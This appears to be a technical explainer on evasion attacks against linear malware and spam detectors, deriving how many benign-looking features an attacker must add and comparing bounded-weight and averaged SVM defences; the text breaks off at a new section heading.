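# Linear malware detectors with bounded weights: how many features must an attacker add to evade detection?

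## Linear detectors and attackers who add harmless-looking features

A malware detector is a program that sorts files into harmful and harmless ones. A linear detector has a long list of properties, called features, each with a number called its weight. It adds up the weights of the features a file has and classifies the file as malware if the total reaches a fixed threshold. Features typical of malware tend to have positive weights, and features typical of harmless files tend to have negative ones.

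An attacker can exploit the same arithmetic by leaving the malicious part of a file alone and adding features with negative weights until the total drops below the threshold. If some of those weights are large, a few additions are enough. One defence caps the size of every weight, so that no single addition can lower the total by much. Much of the research on these attacks and defences concerns Android apps, where defenders face a large volume of files. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) report in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* that the security company Kaspersky observed 815,735 new malicious installation packages in 2025.

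### From an app to a list of ones and zeros

The usual way of turning an Android app into features comes from *Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014). Drebin is a static detector, so it examines an app without running it. It extracts text strings from the app's manifest, a file in which every Android app must declare its parts and the access it requests. It also extracts strings from the app's compiled code, which contains API calls (calls to functions that the operating system provides). The strings fall into eight sets.

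| Source | Feature set | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest | Hardware components | Hardware the app asks for, such as the camera or GPS |
| Manifest | Requested permissions | Access the app asks the user for, such as sending text messages |
| Manifest | App components | Names of the app's screens, background services and so on |
| Manifest | Filtered intents | System events the app reacts to, such as the phone having restarted |
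| Code | Restricted API calls | Calls that need a permission |
| Code | Used permissions | Permissions that the app both requests and uses |
| Code | Suspicious API calls | Calls common in malware, such as reading the device's ID |
| Code | Network addresses | IP addresses, host names and web addresses in the code |

Each distinct string gets its own position in a long list, and the position holds a 1 if the app contains the string and a 0 if it doesn't. How often the string occurs, and where, makes no difference. Arp and colleagues illustrate this with an app that sends text messages to expensive premium numbers. Four of its positions look like this:

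| Feature | Value |
|---|---|
| Wi-Fi hardware | 0 |
| Telephony hardware | 1 |
| Permission to send text messages | 1 |
| Permission to delete packages | 0 |

With only these four features, the app is the vector $x = (0, 1, 1, 0)$. The full vector $x \in \{0,1\}^d$ has $d$ positions, and $d$ is large. Arp and colleagues had about 545,000 features. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) describes a 2025 competition in robust Android malware detection that had 1,461,078 features.

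Nearly all of these positions are zero for any given app. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) uses a collection of 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024, in which the median app contains 199 strings. An attacker could try to add any feature whose position is zero.

### The score and the weights

The score of an app is the sum of the weights of the features present, plus a constant. With $w_k$ for the weight of feature $k$ and $b$ for the constant:

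$$f(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{d} w_k x_k + b$$

An absent feature has $x_k = 0$ and adds nothing to the sum. The detector flags the app if $f(x) \ge t$, where $t$ is the threshold. The margin of a detected malware sample is $f(x) - t$.

Arp and colleagues list the features that contributed most to detecting FakeInstaller, a malware family that sends premium text messages. Averaged over the family, the permission to send text messages added 0.84 to the score and the telephony hardware feature added 0.57. If we assume for illustration that the constant is 0 and the threshold is 1, the four-feature app above scores 1.41 on those figures, a margin of 0.41. Adding a single feature with a weight of −0.5 lowers the score to 0.91, so the detector classifies the app as harmless.

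*Android Malware Detection*, a tutorial for the Python library SecML, shows examples of features with negative weights, which count towards harmlessness. It breaks down the scores of two apps from a reduced version of the Drebin data. In the malicious app, the call that reads the network operator's name made up 15% of all contributions by absolute size, and the permission to send text messages made up 13%. Use of the vibration permission and the entry that makes the app appear in the phone's launcher counted towards harmlessness, at about 4% each. In the harmless app, the largest contribution, 8%, came from the permission to make phone calls, which also counted towards harmlessness.

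Permission to place calls, the last of these, is hardly reassuring in itself. A weight only reflects how a feature, in combination with all the others, helped to separate the training files, so malware may also have the feature. Out of more than 1.2 million possible features, the top ten account for about 67% of the total contribution in the malicious app and 48% in the harmless one.

### How a support vector machine sets the weights

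Drebin learns its weights with a linear support vector machine (SVM), which finds the weights and constant that minimize a two-part penalty.

The first, called the hinge loss, penalizes mistakes and near-mistakes on the training files. Each training file $x_i$ has a label $y_i$, which is +1 for malware and −1 for a harmless file, and its hinge loss is $\max(0,\ 1 - y_i f(x_i))$. A malware file that scores 1.3 has a loss of 0. One that scores 0.4 is on the correct side of zero but too close to it, so its loss is 0.6. One that scores −2 has a loss of 3. The signs are reversed for harmless files, so they need a score of −1 or lower to have a loss of 0.

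The second part is half the sum of the squared weights, which discourages the method from fitting accidents of the training data. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, write the whole objective, for $n$ training files, as

$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \ \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{d} w_k^2 \;+\; C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\bigl(0,\ 1 - y_i f(x_i)\bigr)$$

The number $C$ sets how heavily training errors count against large weights.

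Squaring the weights does favour some spreading across features. One weight of 1 adds 0.5 to the objective, while two weights of 0.5 add only 0.25 together. But the penalty doesn't cap any weight. If one feature corrects enough training errors, the SVM will still give it a large weight, and the objective doesn't account for the possibility that an attacker might add that feature later.

### Detection rate at a fixed false positive rate

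Training sets the SVM's decision boundary at a score of zero, but whoever runs the detector can move the threshold afterwards. Lowering it catches more malware but also flags more harmless files. The detection rate (the share of malware flagged) means little without the false positive rate (the share of harmless files flagged), because a detector that flags every file has a detection rate of 100%.

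Researchers get around this by first fixing the false positive rate, setting the threshold so that, say, 1% of harmless files reach it, and then measuring how much malware does. Arp and colleagues tested Drebin this way on 123,453 harmless apps and 5,560 malicious ones, training on about two thirds and testing on the rest, over ten random splits. Drebin detected 94% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1%. Random splits make the test somewhat easier than real use, because the training data include apps newer than some of the test apps.

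Arp and colleagues justified a 1% false positive rate by the number of apps on a phone. The average American smartphone had 41 apps in 2012, so a 1% rate means less than one false alarm per phone. The 2025 competition also required entrants to stay below 1%, on the grounds that false alarms annoy users and block apps needlessly. But this limit is a convention that suits a phone better than an app store. Google Play had more than 1.5 million apps in June 2025, so a 1% rate would flag over 15,000 harmless apps. The ten commercial scanners in the Drebin study had false positive rates between 0% and 0.3%.

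### Good words

This attack predates Android malware detection. Spammers had long padded their messages with words typical of legitimate email when Lowd and Meek measured how well this worked in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005). They trained two common kinds of filter on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users. A naive Bayes filter weights each word by how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail. A maximum entropy filter (a form of logistic regression) adjusts all the weights together to separate the two classes. Both filters add up the weights of the words in a message and compare the total with a threshold, so both are linear detectors.

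To compare the two, Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored exactly 1 above the threshold. Adding any list of words whose weights sum to −1 then gets half of the blocked spam through. An attacker with no access to the filter, choosing words that are common in ordinary English but rare in spam, needed 112 words against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam. An attacker who could send test messages and see which were blocked needed just 29 words against naive Bayes and 9 against maximum entropy, though finding them took more than 60,000 test messages.

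The maximum entropy filter was the more accurate of the two, missing 31% less spam at the same false positive rate. It was also much easier for the well-informed attacker to beat, because its weights went as low as −0.63, compared with −0.13 for naive Bayes. When Lowd and Meek retrained it with a stronger preference for small weights, the attacks that used test messages needed 60% to 100% more words. They expected that shrinking the weights further would make the filter less accurate on ordinary spam, and they recommended frequent retraining as the defense.

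Most of their tests allowed a false positive rate of 10%. When they briefly tried 5%, the filters became more vulnerable. This is expected, because reducing false positives requires a higher threshold, which leaves every detected message with a smaller margin.

### Why attackers add and seldom remove

Removing features from a malicious app is risky because the app still has to run, whereas a spam message still works after almost any edit that leaves it readable. Demontis and colleagues point out that an app that no longer requests a permission can't do whatever needed that permission. They add that attackers can disguise some features in the code, but the disguise may itself bring in calls that look suspicious, and a careless change can make Android shut the app down when its integrity checks fail.

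Adding features is much safer, because a permission that the app requests but never uses has no effect on what the app does, and neither does code that never runs. Each still changes a 0 to a 1 in the feature vector. In 2014, Arp and colleagues listed the insertion of benign features among Drebin's limitations.

An additive attack changes $x$ into a vector $x'$ that keeps every 1 and turns some of the 0s into 1s. An attacker who knows the weights would start by adding the features with the most negative weights.

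Defenders can filter out some added features, however. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, point out that a defender can look for unused permissions and discard them before computing the score. Demontis and colleagues note that a detector can also skip uncalled code by analysing only the parts of the program that can run. A few additions may escape such checks more easily than a hundred.

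### Which attacks count

The attacker adds features after training, when the weights are already fixed. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this evasion, because the attacker modifies the file that a trained model classifies. Bounded weights are a defence against evasion. In a poisoning attack, the attacker instead changes the model by interfering with its training, for example by slipping doctored files into the training data.

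In a feature-space attack, the researcher edits the vector of ones and zeros directly and recomputes the score. In a problem-space attack, the researcher modifies the real app, which must still work afterwards. Pierazzi and colleagues explain that a change to the vector doesn't simply translate into a change to the app, because there is generally no way to reconstruct an app from a vector, and changing a real app often adds unintended features. Feature-space attacks are fast and exact, which makes them good for measuring a detector's worst case, but Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues note that a vector that evades the detector may not correspond to any app that runs.

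### Why anyone still uses linear detectors

More flexible models now detect more. On apps from July 2022 to December 2024, with monthly retraining, *More Is Never Less* gives Drebin's SVM an F1 score of 30.5, against 48.1 for the best model tested. (F1 combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, and 100 is perfect.)

Linear detectors have stayed in use anyway, partly because they need little memory and computation. The detector only has to add up the weights of the features an app contains. The Drebin model that Arp and colleagues put on phones took up about 280 kilobytes, and checking an app took 10 seconds on average across five phones, or three quarters of a second on a desktop computer of the time. The score is also easy to explain, because the features with the largest weights in the sum contributed most to the alarm. Drebin describes these features to the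 user in plain sentences.

The linear SVM's simplicity also makes it a good baseline for research. *DRMD* (2025), which applies reinforcement learning to malware detection, includes it for that reason. Three of the five qualifying methods in the 2025 competition were SVMs. The linear SVM is useful for studying evasion because its score is a sum, so anyone who knows the weights can calculate exactly how much each added feature will change the score.

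The defence is meant to keep these advantages while making evasion harder. Demontis and colleagues, whose bounded-weight SVM is called Sec-SVM, want the weights spread evenly over many features, so that each addition lowers the score only slightly and the attacker has to make many of them. Each further change to a working app risks breaking it or leaving traces that someone notices. Ideally, the detector would still catch nearly as much unmodified malware as before at the same 1% false positive rate.

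## Counting the features an attacker must add

The worst case for a detector is an attacker who knows its features, weights and threshold. Researchers call this a white-box or perfect-knowledge attack. Demontis and colleagues consider it unlikely in practice, but they simulate it because it sets an upper limit on the damage. An attacker who has to estimate the weights can't do better than one who knows them. For a linear detector whose features are all 0 or 1, computing this worst case takes little more than sorting the weights and adding some of them up.

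### The best attack starts with the most negative weights

When the detector flags a malware file, the file's score exceeds the threshold by a margin $m$. Adding an absent feature $k$ changes the score by $w_k$, whatever else the file contains. The attacker therefore adds absent features in order of weight, starting with the most negative, until the score falls below the threshold. This method is called greedy because it chooses the feature that lowers the score most at each step, without considering later steps.

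Suppose an ordinary SVM flags a file with a score 1.5 above the threshold, and the most negative weights among the features the file lacks are −0.9, −0.7 and −0.4. Adding the first feature lowers the score to 0.6 above the threshold, and adding the second lowers it to 0.1 below. The file's evasion count, the smallest number of added features that brings its score below the threshold, is therefore two.

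To write this down in general, let $a_1 \ge a_2 \ge a_3 \ge \dots$ be the sizes of the negative weights of the absent features, largest first. After $K$ additions the greedy attack has lowered the score by

$$A_K = a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_K$$

and the evasion count is the first $K$ at which this exceeds the margin:

$$N(x) = \min\{K : A_K > m\}$$

The reduction in score must exceed the margin $m$, because a file that scores exactly at the threshold still counts as malware. If the absolute values of the absent features' negative weights sum to $m$ or less, no additive attack works on that file.

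### Why no smaller set of features works

The proof assumes that the attacker can add features independently, in any combination. If a set of $K$ features that the file lacks isn't the top $K$ of the ranking, it contains at least one lower-ranked feature and omits at least one of the top $K$. Replacing the lower-ranked feature with the omitted one never makes the total reduction smaller. Repeating this swap turns the set into the top $K$, so no set of $K$ features can lower the score by more than $A_K$.

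Let $N$ be the number of features the greedy attack has added when it first succeeds. Its first $N-1$ additions lower the score by at most $m$. No other set of $N-1$ or fewer features lowers the score more, so $N$ is the evasion count.

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) prove a more general version, in which features may be removed as well as added. They wanted to explain a classifier's decisions by finding the smallest change to an input that would have changed the outcome. For a linear classifier, ranking the features finds this change quickly. For neural networks with several layers, they show that the problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that solves every case in time polynomial in the network's size.

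More flexible detectors often have a different kind of guarantee. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) describes a detector built from decision trees that makes many randomly altered copies of a file's 2,381 feature values, classifies each copy and takes a vote. The share of copies classified as malicious gives a distance in feature space within which the verdict should stay the same. This guarantee is statistical and doesn't translate directly into the number of features an attacker must add.

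The greedy ranking also gives the lowest score an attacker can reach with a fixed number of additions. An attacker may want a score well below the threshold because, as *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017) points out, a slight adjustment of the threshold is enough to catch a file that only just evades detection. In the example above, lowering the threshold by 0.1 would catch the file with two additions, but a third addition, with weight −0.4, would put its score 0.5 below the original threshold.

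*Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) measured how many changes an attacker needs to evade a linear detector of Twitter bots. On 41 bot accounts, the best attack needed an average of 2.2 changes to flip the decision and 3.9 to make the detector at least 75% confident that the account was human.

### A guarantee from the most negative weight

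The exact count depends on which features a file already has. A simpler guarantee needs only the margin and the most negative weight. If no weight is below $-c$, one addition lowers the score by at most $c$, and $K$ additions lower it by at most $Kc$. The attacker needs $Kc > m$, so $K$ must be greater than $m/c$. The smallest whole number greater than $m/c$ is

$$N(x) \ \ge\ \left\lfloor \frac{m}{c} \right\rfloor + 1$$

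where the brackets mean rounding down. Demontis and colleagues justify Sec-SVM with much the same reasoning. They define a detector's sensitivity as the fall in the score per changed feature, and show that it can't exceed the largest weight by absolute size.

Suppose a detector has no weight below −0.2 and gives a file a score 1.1 above the threshold for flagging it. Each added feature lowers the score by at most 0.2, and 1.1 / 0.2 = 5.5, so the attacker must add at least six features. Adding five would leave the score at least 0.1 above the threshold.

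The true count can be much higher, because the formula assumes that every added feature lowers the score by the full $c$. If only two of the absent features have a weight of −0.2 and the rest have −0.05, adding those two lowers the score by 0.4 and leaves a margin of 0.7. Fourteen more bring the score to the threshold, and a fifteenth takes it below, for a total of 17.

Kulynych and colleagues found that the true minimum cost for their Twitter bots was up to 26 times higher than a formula of this kind predicted. Part of the gap arose because the formula let the attacker change a single value by any amount, while the real changes moved in fixed steps. The formula should be closer to exact for Sec-SVM. Demontis and colleagues note that tight bounds tend to push the weights to one limit or the other, so many features with weights at or near $-c$ will usually be missing from a file.

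### Small weights don't help if the margins shrink too

If both numbers in the last example are halved, so that no weight is below −0.1 and the margin is 0.55, the ratio is still 5.5 and the attacker still needs six additions. Multiplying any linear detector's weights, constant and threshold by the same positive number leaves every decision unchanged. Lowd and Meek (2005) note this in *Adversarial Learning*, where they work out how an attacker could reconstruct a filter's weights. Someone could take an SVM whose largest weight is 2.5, divide everything by five and truthfully report that no weight exceeds 0.5, but the attacker would have to add as many features as before.

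The number of features an attacker must add therefore depends on the ratio of the margin to the largest weight, and a cap improves this ratio only if the margin shrinks proportionally less than the largest weight. Suppose three features with a weight of 0.5 each contribute 1.5 points to a malware file's score. If weights are capped at 0.2 in both directions, those features can contribute at most 0.6. Other features of the file must then contribute the remaining 0.9 to preserve the margin. Whether training can find such features depends on the data.

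Demontis and colleagues report the largest weight in each of the three main detectors they compared, averaged over ten runs: about 2.5 for the ordinary SVM, 1 for an average of 50 SVMs trained on random parts of the data, and 0.5 for Sec-SVM. A white-box attack needed two changes to lower the ordinary SVM's detection rate to 60%, and fifteen to lower Sec-SVM's to the same level. Sec-SVM's largest weight was a fifth of the ordinary SVM's, but the attacker needed over seven times as many changes, so the largest weight alone doesn't account for the improvement.

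The ratio also depends on the threshold. If the operator in the example raises the threshold by 0.3, the margin drops from 1.1 to 0.8. Four additions at −0.2 then bring the score exactly to the threshold and a fifth takes it below, so the attacker needs five additions instead of six. As with good-word attacks on spam filters, raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes evasion easier, so comparisons of robustness should hold the false positive rate fixed. Otherwise a detector can appear robust only because its low threshold makes it flag more files, both benign and malicious.

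### From one file to a whole test set

The number of features an attacker must add is counted separately for each file. If a malware file scores 0.05 above the threshold, the attacker can evade detection by adding one feature with a weight of −0.2, which a cap of −0.2 still allows. In general, one addition may be enough for any file whose margin is smaller than $c$.

The number of features an attacker must add can vary widely between files. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek simulated an attacker who could add or disguise words in spam and test the results against a filter. Against naive Bayes, an attacker with a list of 23,000 dictionary words needed a median of 23 changes, but the hardest message took 723. Against the maximum entropy filter, which had more large weights, the median was 10 and the maximum 49. These counts weren't quite the minimum, but comparison with the greedy calculation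 showed they were never more than 50% above it.

Averaging the counts gives a single figure for a test set, which Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020) call "hardness of evasion" in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*. The average doesn't show how much the counts vary. If half the malware needs one added feature and the other half needs 19, the average is ten, but an attacker who adds only one feature still gets half of the malware past the detector.

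A more useful number comes from fixing a budget, the largest number of additions the attacker may make. The guaranteed detection rate at budget $K$ is the share of malware that the detector still flags after the best possible attack with at most $K$ additions. For $n$ malware files with margins $m_1, \dots, m_n$, it is

$$D(K) = \frac{\text{number of files with } m_i \ge A_K(x_i)}{n}$$

where $A_K(x_i)$ is the sum of the $K$ largest reductions available for file $x_i$. Malware that the detector misses without any attack has a negative margin, so it counts in $n$ but never in the numerator. At $K = 0$ the formula gives the ordinary detection rate.

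The defender can compute this without searching for attacks or building modified vectors. They sort the detector's negative weights once. Then, for each malware file, they go down the sorted list, skip the features the file already has, add up the first $K$ remaining weights and compare the total with the margin. They skip few features because a typical Android app contains only a couple of hundred of the possible ones.

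Using only the most negative weight is quicker still. The share of files with $m_i \ge Kc$ is never higher than $D(K)$, so it is a safe estimate. Here are five invented malware files and a detector with no weight below −0.2:

| File | Margin | Additions the attacker needs, at least |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.3 | None (already missed) |
| B | 0.1 | 1 |
| C | 0.5 | 3 |
| D | 1.1 | 6 |
| E | 2.0 | 11 |

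Without an attack, the detector flags four of the five, a detection rate of 80%. With a budget of one or two additions, the guaranteed rate is 60%, since only B of those four can evade detection. The guaranteed rate is 40% for budgets of three to five and 20% for budgets of six to ten. At eleven additions it is zero, although the true rate may be higher if few of the absent features have weights as low as −0.2.

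Zhang and colleagues plot detection against the budget in this way for a spam filter, using budgets of up to 20 words and a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate. Such curves can reveal weaknesses that ordinary accuracy doesn't. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier findings that cutting a filter's vocabulary may leave its accuracy on unmodified spam intact while reducing the number of words an attacker must change.

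The rate is exact for the files in the test set but only an estimate for future malware, which may have smaller margins.

### When the attacker can also remove features

Removing a feature with a positive weight lowers the score, just as adding one with a negative weight does. The greedy attack still works, with the attacker ranking additions and removals together by how much each would lower the score. Barceló and colleagues give an example with weights of 3, −5 and −2 and an input that has the first and third features. Adding the second feature lowers the score by 5, and removing the first lowers it by 3. Removing the third would raise the score by 2, so the attacker keeps it.

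If the attacker can also remove features, the upper limit on the weights matters too. When every weight lies between $-c$ and $u$, a single change can lower the score by at most the larger of $c$ and $u$, so this number replaces $c$ in the guarantee. In the earlier example, the file has a margin of 1.1 and the weights have a lower limit of −0.2. If their upper limit is 0.5, an attacker who can only add features needs at least six. One who can also remove features freely may need only three changes, because removing three features with a weight of 0.5 lowers the score by 1.5.

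An intermediate attacker can remove some features but not others. If the attacker can remove only one feature with a weight of 0.5, a margin of 0.6 remains. Overcoming it takes four additions at −0.2, for a total of five changes. Demontis and colleagues simulate an attacker of this kind, who may add any feature but may remove only features from the code, not the manifest. Their procedure for choosing Sec-SVM's bounds allowed larger positive weights than negative ones. As a result, the best attack on Sec-SVM mostly removed features, while the attack on the ordinary SVM mostly added them.

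A measure that ignores the sign of the weights can therefore mislead. In *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) scored detectors by how evenly they spread their weights, dividing the average absolute weight by the largest. They then simulated attacks on a detector of malicious PDF files in which the attacker could only add features. One variant of the SVM resisted these attacks better than the ordinary SVM even though its weights were less even. They attributed this to the measure, which covers both adding and removing features. A large positive weight lowers the evenness score, but an attacker who can only add features can't exploit it.

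### What breaks the count

The proof assumed that the attacker can add each feature on its own. This is often false, because some features may be impossible to add, or possible only in combination with others. Such restrictions can raise but not lower the number of features the attacker must change, so the evasion count is still a valid lower limit. Finding the true minimum requires a search. Kulynych and colleagues represent the permitted changes as a network of steps, each with a numerical penalty, and look for the path with the lowest total penalty that leads to a file that evades detection. They guide the search using the margin divided by the largest weight, which reduces the number of possibilities to examine by a factor of up to 32.

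A single edit may also add several features at once. In Drebin's feature set, an app that contains a call needing a permission it doesn't request has a 0 for both "requested" and "used". Requesting the permission can turn both into a 1. The attacker still has to change as many features as the evasion count requires, but may need fewer edits to do so. If the extra features have positive weights, however, the attacker has to make more edits to compensate for them.

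The count also relies on features being 0 or 1, so that adding the same one twice has no further effect. The PDF detector's features instead recorded how often each keyword occurred. The best attack was to insert one keyword as many times as possible, because every insertion lowered the score by the full amount. The simulation limited the insertions only to the highest count seen in the training files. With such features, the simple formula gives the number of insertions, all of which may go to a single feature.

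Some additions may cost the attacker more than others. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015) defines the problem as finding the lowest-cost change that alters the decision, and it allows a separate cost for each feature. Adding the features with the most negative weights first can then be a mistake. With a margin of 1, one feature with a weight of −1.1 is enough. But if it costs three units and two features with weights of −0.6 cost one unit each, the pair costs less. Ranking features by score reduction per unit of cost doesn't always give the lowest-cost set either, because the attacker can't add half a feature to make up the exact amount needed.

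Even an exact count of added features may be a poor measure of the attacker's effort. An attacker who alters an image has to keep the change small, or people will notice. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) argues that this doesn't apply to malware, because the victim never looks at the file's contents, so even a large change has little downside for the attacker. It adds that padding a file with useless content can alter almost any feature that static analysis collects. On this view, needing a hundred additions deters an attacker only if many of them are hard to make or easy for the defender to spot. The survey *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* (2020) likewise treats a linear classifier's robustness to small changes in its feature vector as a question that can be settled mathematically, and identifies the main challenge as extracting features that hold up under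 manipulation.

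## Choosing how to constrain the weights

An ordinary SVM relies most on the features that best separate its training files, so an attacker would change those first. Researchers have tried to spread the weights more evenly by rescaling features, averaging several detectors, training against simulated attacks and changing the penalty in the SVM's objective. Some methods only make large weights less likely, while others limit how far a given number of changes can lower the score.

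### Making strong features count for less

Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, argued for even weights in linear classifiers such as spam filters. Such a filter gives its largest weights to the words that best separate spam from legitimate mail in the training data, and a spammer can often guess these words. If the filter gives them less weight and less predictive words more, the spammer has to change more words, although the filter may become less accurate on ordinary spam.

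Rescaling the features is one way to do this. A feature that is present normally has the value 1. If the defender changes this to 0.5 for a strong feature, the SVM must double the feature's weight to get the same effect on the score. With $s_k$ for the value of feature $k$ when present and $w_k$ for its effect on the score, the SVM's penalty on the weights becomes

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\left(\frac{w_k}{s_k}\right)^2$$

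An effect of 1 adds 0.5 to the penalty at full scale and 2 at half scale. The higher penalty tends to spread the effect over other features, but a strong feature can still keep a large effect if it corrects enough training errors. The defender must also choose which features to scale down and by how much.

SpamAssassin is a spam filter that adds up the weights of several hundred yes-or-no tests. Its developers start from weights produced by a learning algorithm and adjust them by hand, because they don't consider the learned weights reliable enough. In version 3.2.5, the adjusted weights were much more even than those an SVM learned for the same tests, and they made the filter harder to evade but less accurate on unmodified mail. Drebin has hundreds of thousands of weights, which is too many to adjust by hand.

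### Averaging many detectors

Kolcz and Teo also trained several detectors on random selections of the features and averaged them. For $L$ linear detectors, the weight of feature $k$ in the average is

$$w_k = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} w_k^{(j)}$$

where $w_k^{(j)}$ is its weight in detector $j$, or zero if that detector didn't use the feature. The average is itself a linear detector, so scoring a file takes no longer than with a single SVM. Only training takes longer.

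Kolcz and Teo reasoned that a strong feature will be missing from some of the random selections, and detectors trained without it must give more weight to the weaker ones. Suppose an SVM gives three harmless-looking features weights of −1.0, −0.1 and −0.1. Trained without the strongest feature, it gives the other two −0.5 each. The average of these two detectors has weights of −0.5, −0.3 and −0.3. If a malware file has a margin of 0.9 under both the original SVM and the average, the attacker must add one feature to evade the original and all three to evade the average.

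Selecting training files at random can have a similar effect. A feature may look very informative because of a particular group of files, and detectors trained without some of those files will rely on it less. Demontis and colleagues used both kinds of selection in the averaged detector mentioned earlier, training each of its 50 SVMs on 80% of the training files and 50% of the features.

However, averaging doesn't guarantee any particular limit on the weights, and its effectiveness depends on the data. For spam filters that use words as features, random selections of messages have helped more than random selections of words. With SVMs, selecting words at random made the weights slightly more even but didn't make evasion harder. For SpamAssassin, selecting features worked better. Only nine of its tests separate spam from legitimate mail very well, so many of the detectors trained on a small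 selection had few or none of them.

### Training against the worst deletion

The methods so far even out the weights without considering any particular attack. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, instead built the attack into training. They assumed that up to $K$ features of any file might disappear after training, perhaps because a sensor fails or a spammer stops using certain words. They then trained the detector to minimize its loss when the most damaging $K$ features are missing from each file.

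Suppose two detectors both give a malware file a score of 1.6. In one, the file's three features contribute 1.2, 0.3 and 0.1, and in the other 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. Both have a hinge loss of zero because the score is above 1, so the hinge loss alone gives no reason to prefer either. But if the feature with the largest contribution is deleted, the uneven detector's score drops to 0.4 and its loss rises to 0.6, while the even detector still scores 1.0 and has no loss. Training against one deletion therefore favours the even detector.

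In general, the loss on file $i$ after the worst deletion is

$$\max\bigl(0,\ 1 - y_i f(x_i) + s_i\bigr)$$

where $s_i$ is the sum of the $K$ largest values of $y_i w_k x_{ik}$. These are the contributions that most help to classify the file correctly. Globerson and Roweis add up this loss over the training files and keep the SVM's usual penalty on squared weights.

The difficulty is that the most damaging features change as the weights change, so the training method can't fix them in advance. Globerson and Roweis solve this by writing the sum of the $K$ largest contributions as a minimum over a single number $z$:

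$$s_i = \min_z\ \Bigl[\,Kz + \sum_{k=1}^{d}\max(0,\ y_i w_k x_{ik} - z)\Bigr]$$

For the contributions 1.2, 0.3 and 0.1 and two deletions, setting $z$ to 0.3 gives 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5, the sum of the two largest contributions. No other value of $z$ gives less. The training method can therefore choose $z$ for each file together with the weights, without trying every possible deletion. The result is a quadratic program, a standard type of optimization problem that can be solved efficiently.

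The problem is still large, because the number of variables grows with the number of files times the number of features. An ordinary SVM needs only about as many variables as files and features combined. Globerson and Roweis considered their method feasible for roughly a thousand files and a thousand features. Demontis and colleagues trained on 30,000 apps with 10,000 features, for which that method would need around 300 million variables. *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features* (Dekel, Shamir and Xiao, 2010) later turned training against deleted features into a linear program whose structure makes it faster to solve. It also gives a second method based on the perceptron, which adjusts the weights one training example at a time.

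In Globerson and Roweis's tests, their detector coped with missing features better than an SVM. One test used pairs of handwritten digits that are hard for an SVM to distinguish, with only 50 training images per digit. As they removed up to 150 of the 784 pixels from the test images, their detector's error rate rose more slowly than the SVM's. On a public collection of 4,601 emails with 57 word features, again with 50 training examples, their detector made fewer errors even when no features were missing. On 5,000 emails from one author's mailbox, it did better for up to 20 deletions. Beyond that, both detectors did no better than always guessing the more common class.

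But the pixels in the digit test disappeared at random, whereas an attacker would choose the most damaging ones. Because the losses were random, the best $K$ was much lower than the number of missing pixels. For the digits 4 and 7 with 50 pixels missing, results improved only up to $K = 25$. The training sets were also tiny for malware detection, and an ordinary SVM may need less help when it has tens of thousands of examples.

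Training against deletions doesn't directly address an attacker who adds features either. Deleting features from malware files discourages large positive weights, and deleting them from harmless files discourages large negative ones. The second effect should make additive attacks harder, but the objective never includes malware with harmless-looking features added. A defender could use the same formula for additions by replacing the contributions of present features with the reductions that adding absent features could cause. But an Android app lacks almost all possible features, so it would be hard to keep the problem small.

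### From a change in score to the largest weight

Demontis and colleagues wanted a method that would work for large numbers of apps and features. They began with the detector's sensitivity, the fall in the score divided by the number of changed features. If an attacker changes $K$ features that are each 0 or 1, and $|w_{(1)}|, |w_{(2)}|, \dots$ are the absolute weights in descending order, then

$$\frac{f(x)-f(x')}{K}\ \le\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}|w_{(k)}|\ \le\ \max_k |w_k|$$

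The first inequality holds because $K$ changes can't lower the score by more than the sum of the $K$ largest absolute weights. The second holds because an average can't exceed its largest term. With absolute weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, for example, two changes lower the score by at most 0.9, or 0.45 per change, which is below the largest weight of 0.6. Demontis and colleagues concluded that reducing the largest weight makes a linear detector less sensitive to attack.

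The comparison between detectors assumes that each detector's absolute weights sum to one. Dividing a detector's score by the sum of its absolute weights ensures this without changing any decision. The sensitivity to the worst possible change then lies between $1/d$, when all $d$ features have equally large weights, and 1, when a single feature has all the weight. With 10,000 features, equally large weights would each have an absolute value of 0.0001.

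This comparison leaves out the margin, which can differ considerably between two detectors whose weights both sum to one. Suppose one detector has a largest weight of 0.01 and gives a malware file a margin of 0.045. The attacker must add at least five features. Another has a largest weight of 0.02 but gives the same file a margin of 0.21, so the attacker must add at least eleven. The second detector is harder to evade even though it is twice as sensitive by this measure. A detector with equal weights could still be useless if most malware barely reaches the threshold.

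The bound is correct, but low sensitivity is useful only if training also keeps the margins large. In an SVM, the hinge loss encourages this. Every malware training file that scores below 1 adds to the loss, so the SVM can't simply shrink all the weights and scores together. If no weight is below $-c$ and the threshold is zero, a malware file with no hinge loss has a margin of at least 1, and the attacker must add at least

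$$\left\lfloor\frac{1}{c}\right\rfloor + 1$$

features. That is three additions for a limit of 0.5 and eleven for a limit of 0.1. If the limit is so tight that a file can't reach a score of 1, the file adds to the loss and the guarantee no longer applies to it.

### Each penalty matches a kind of noise

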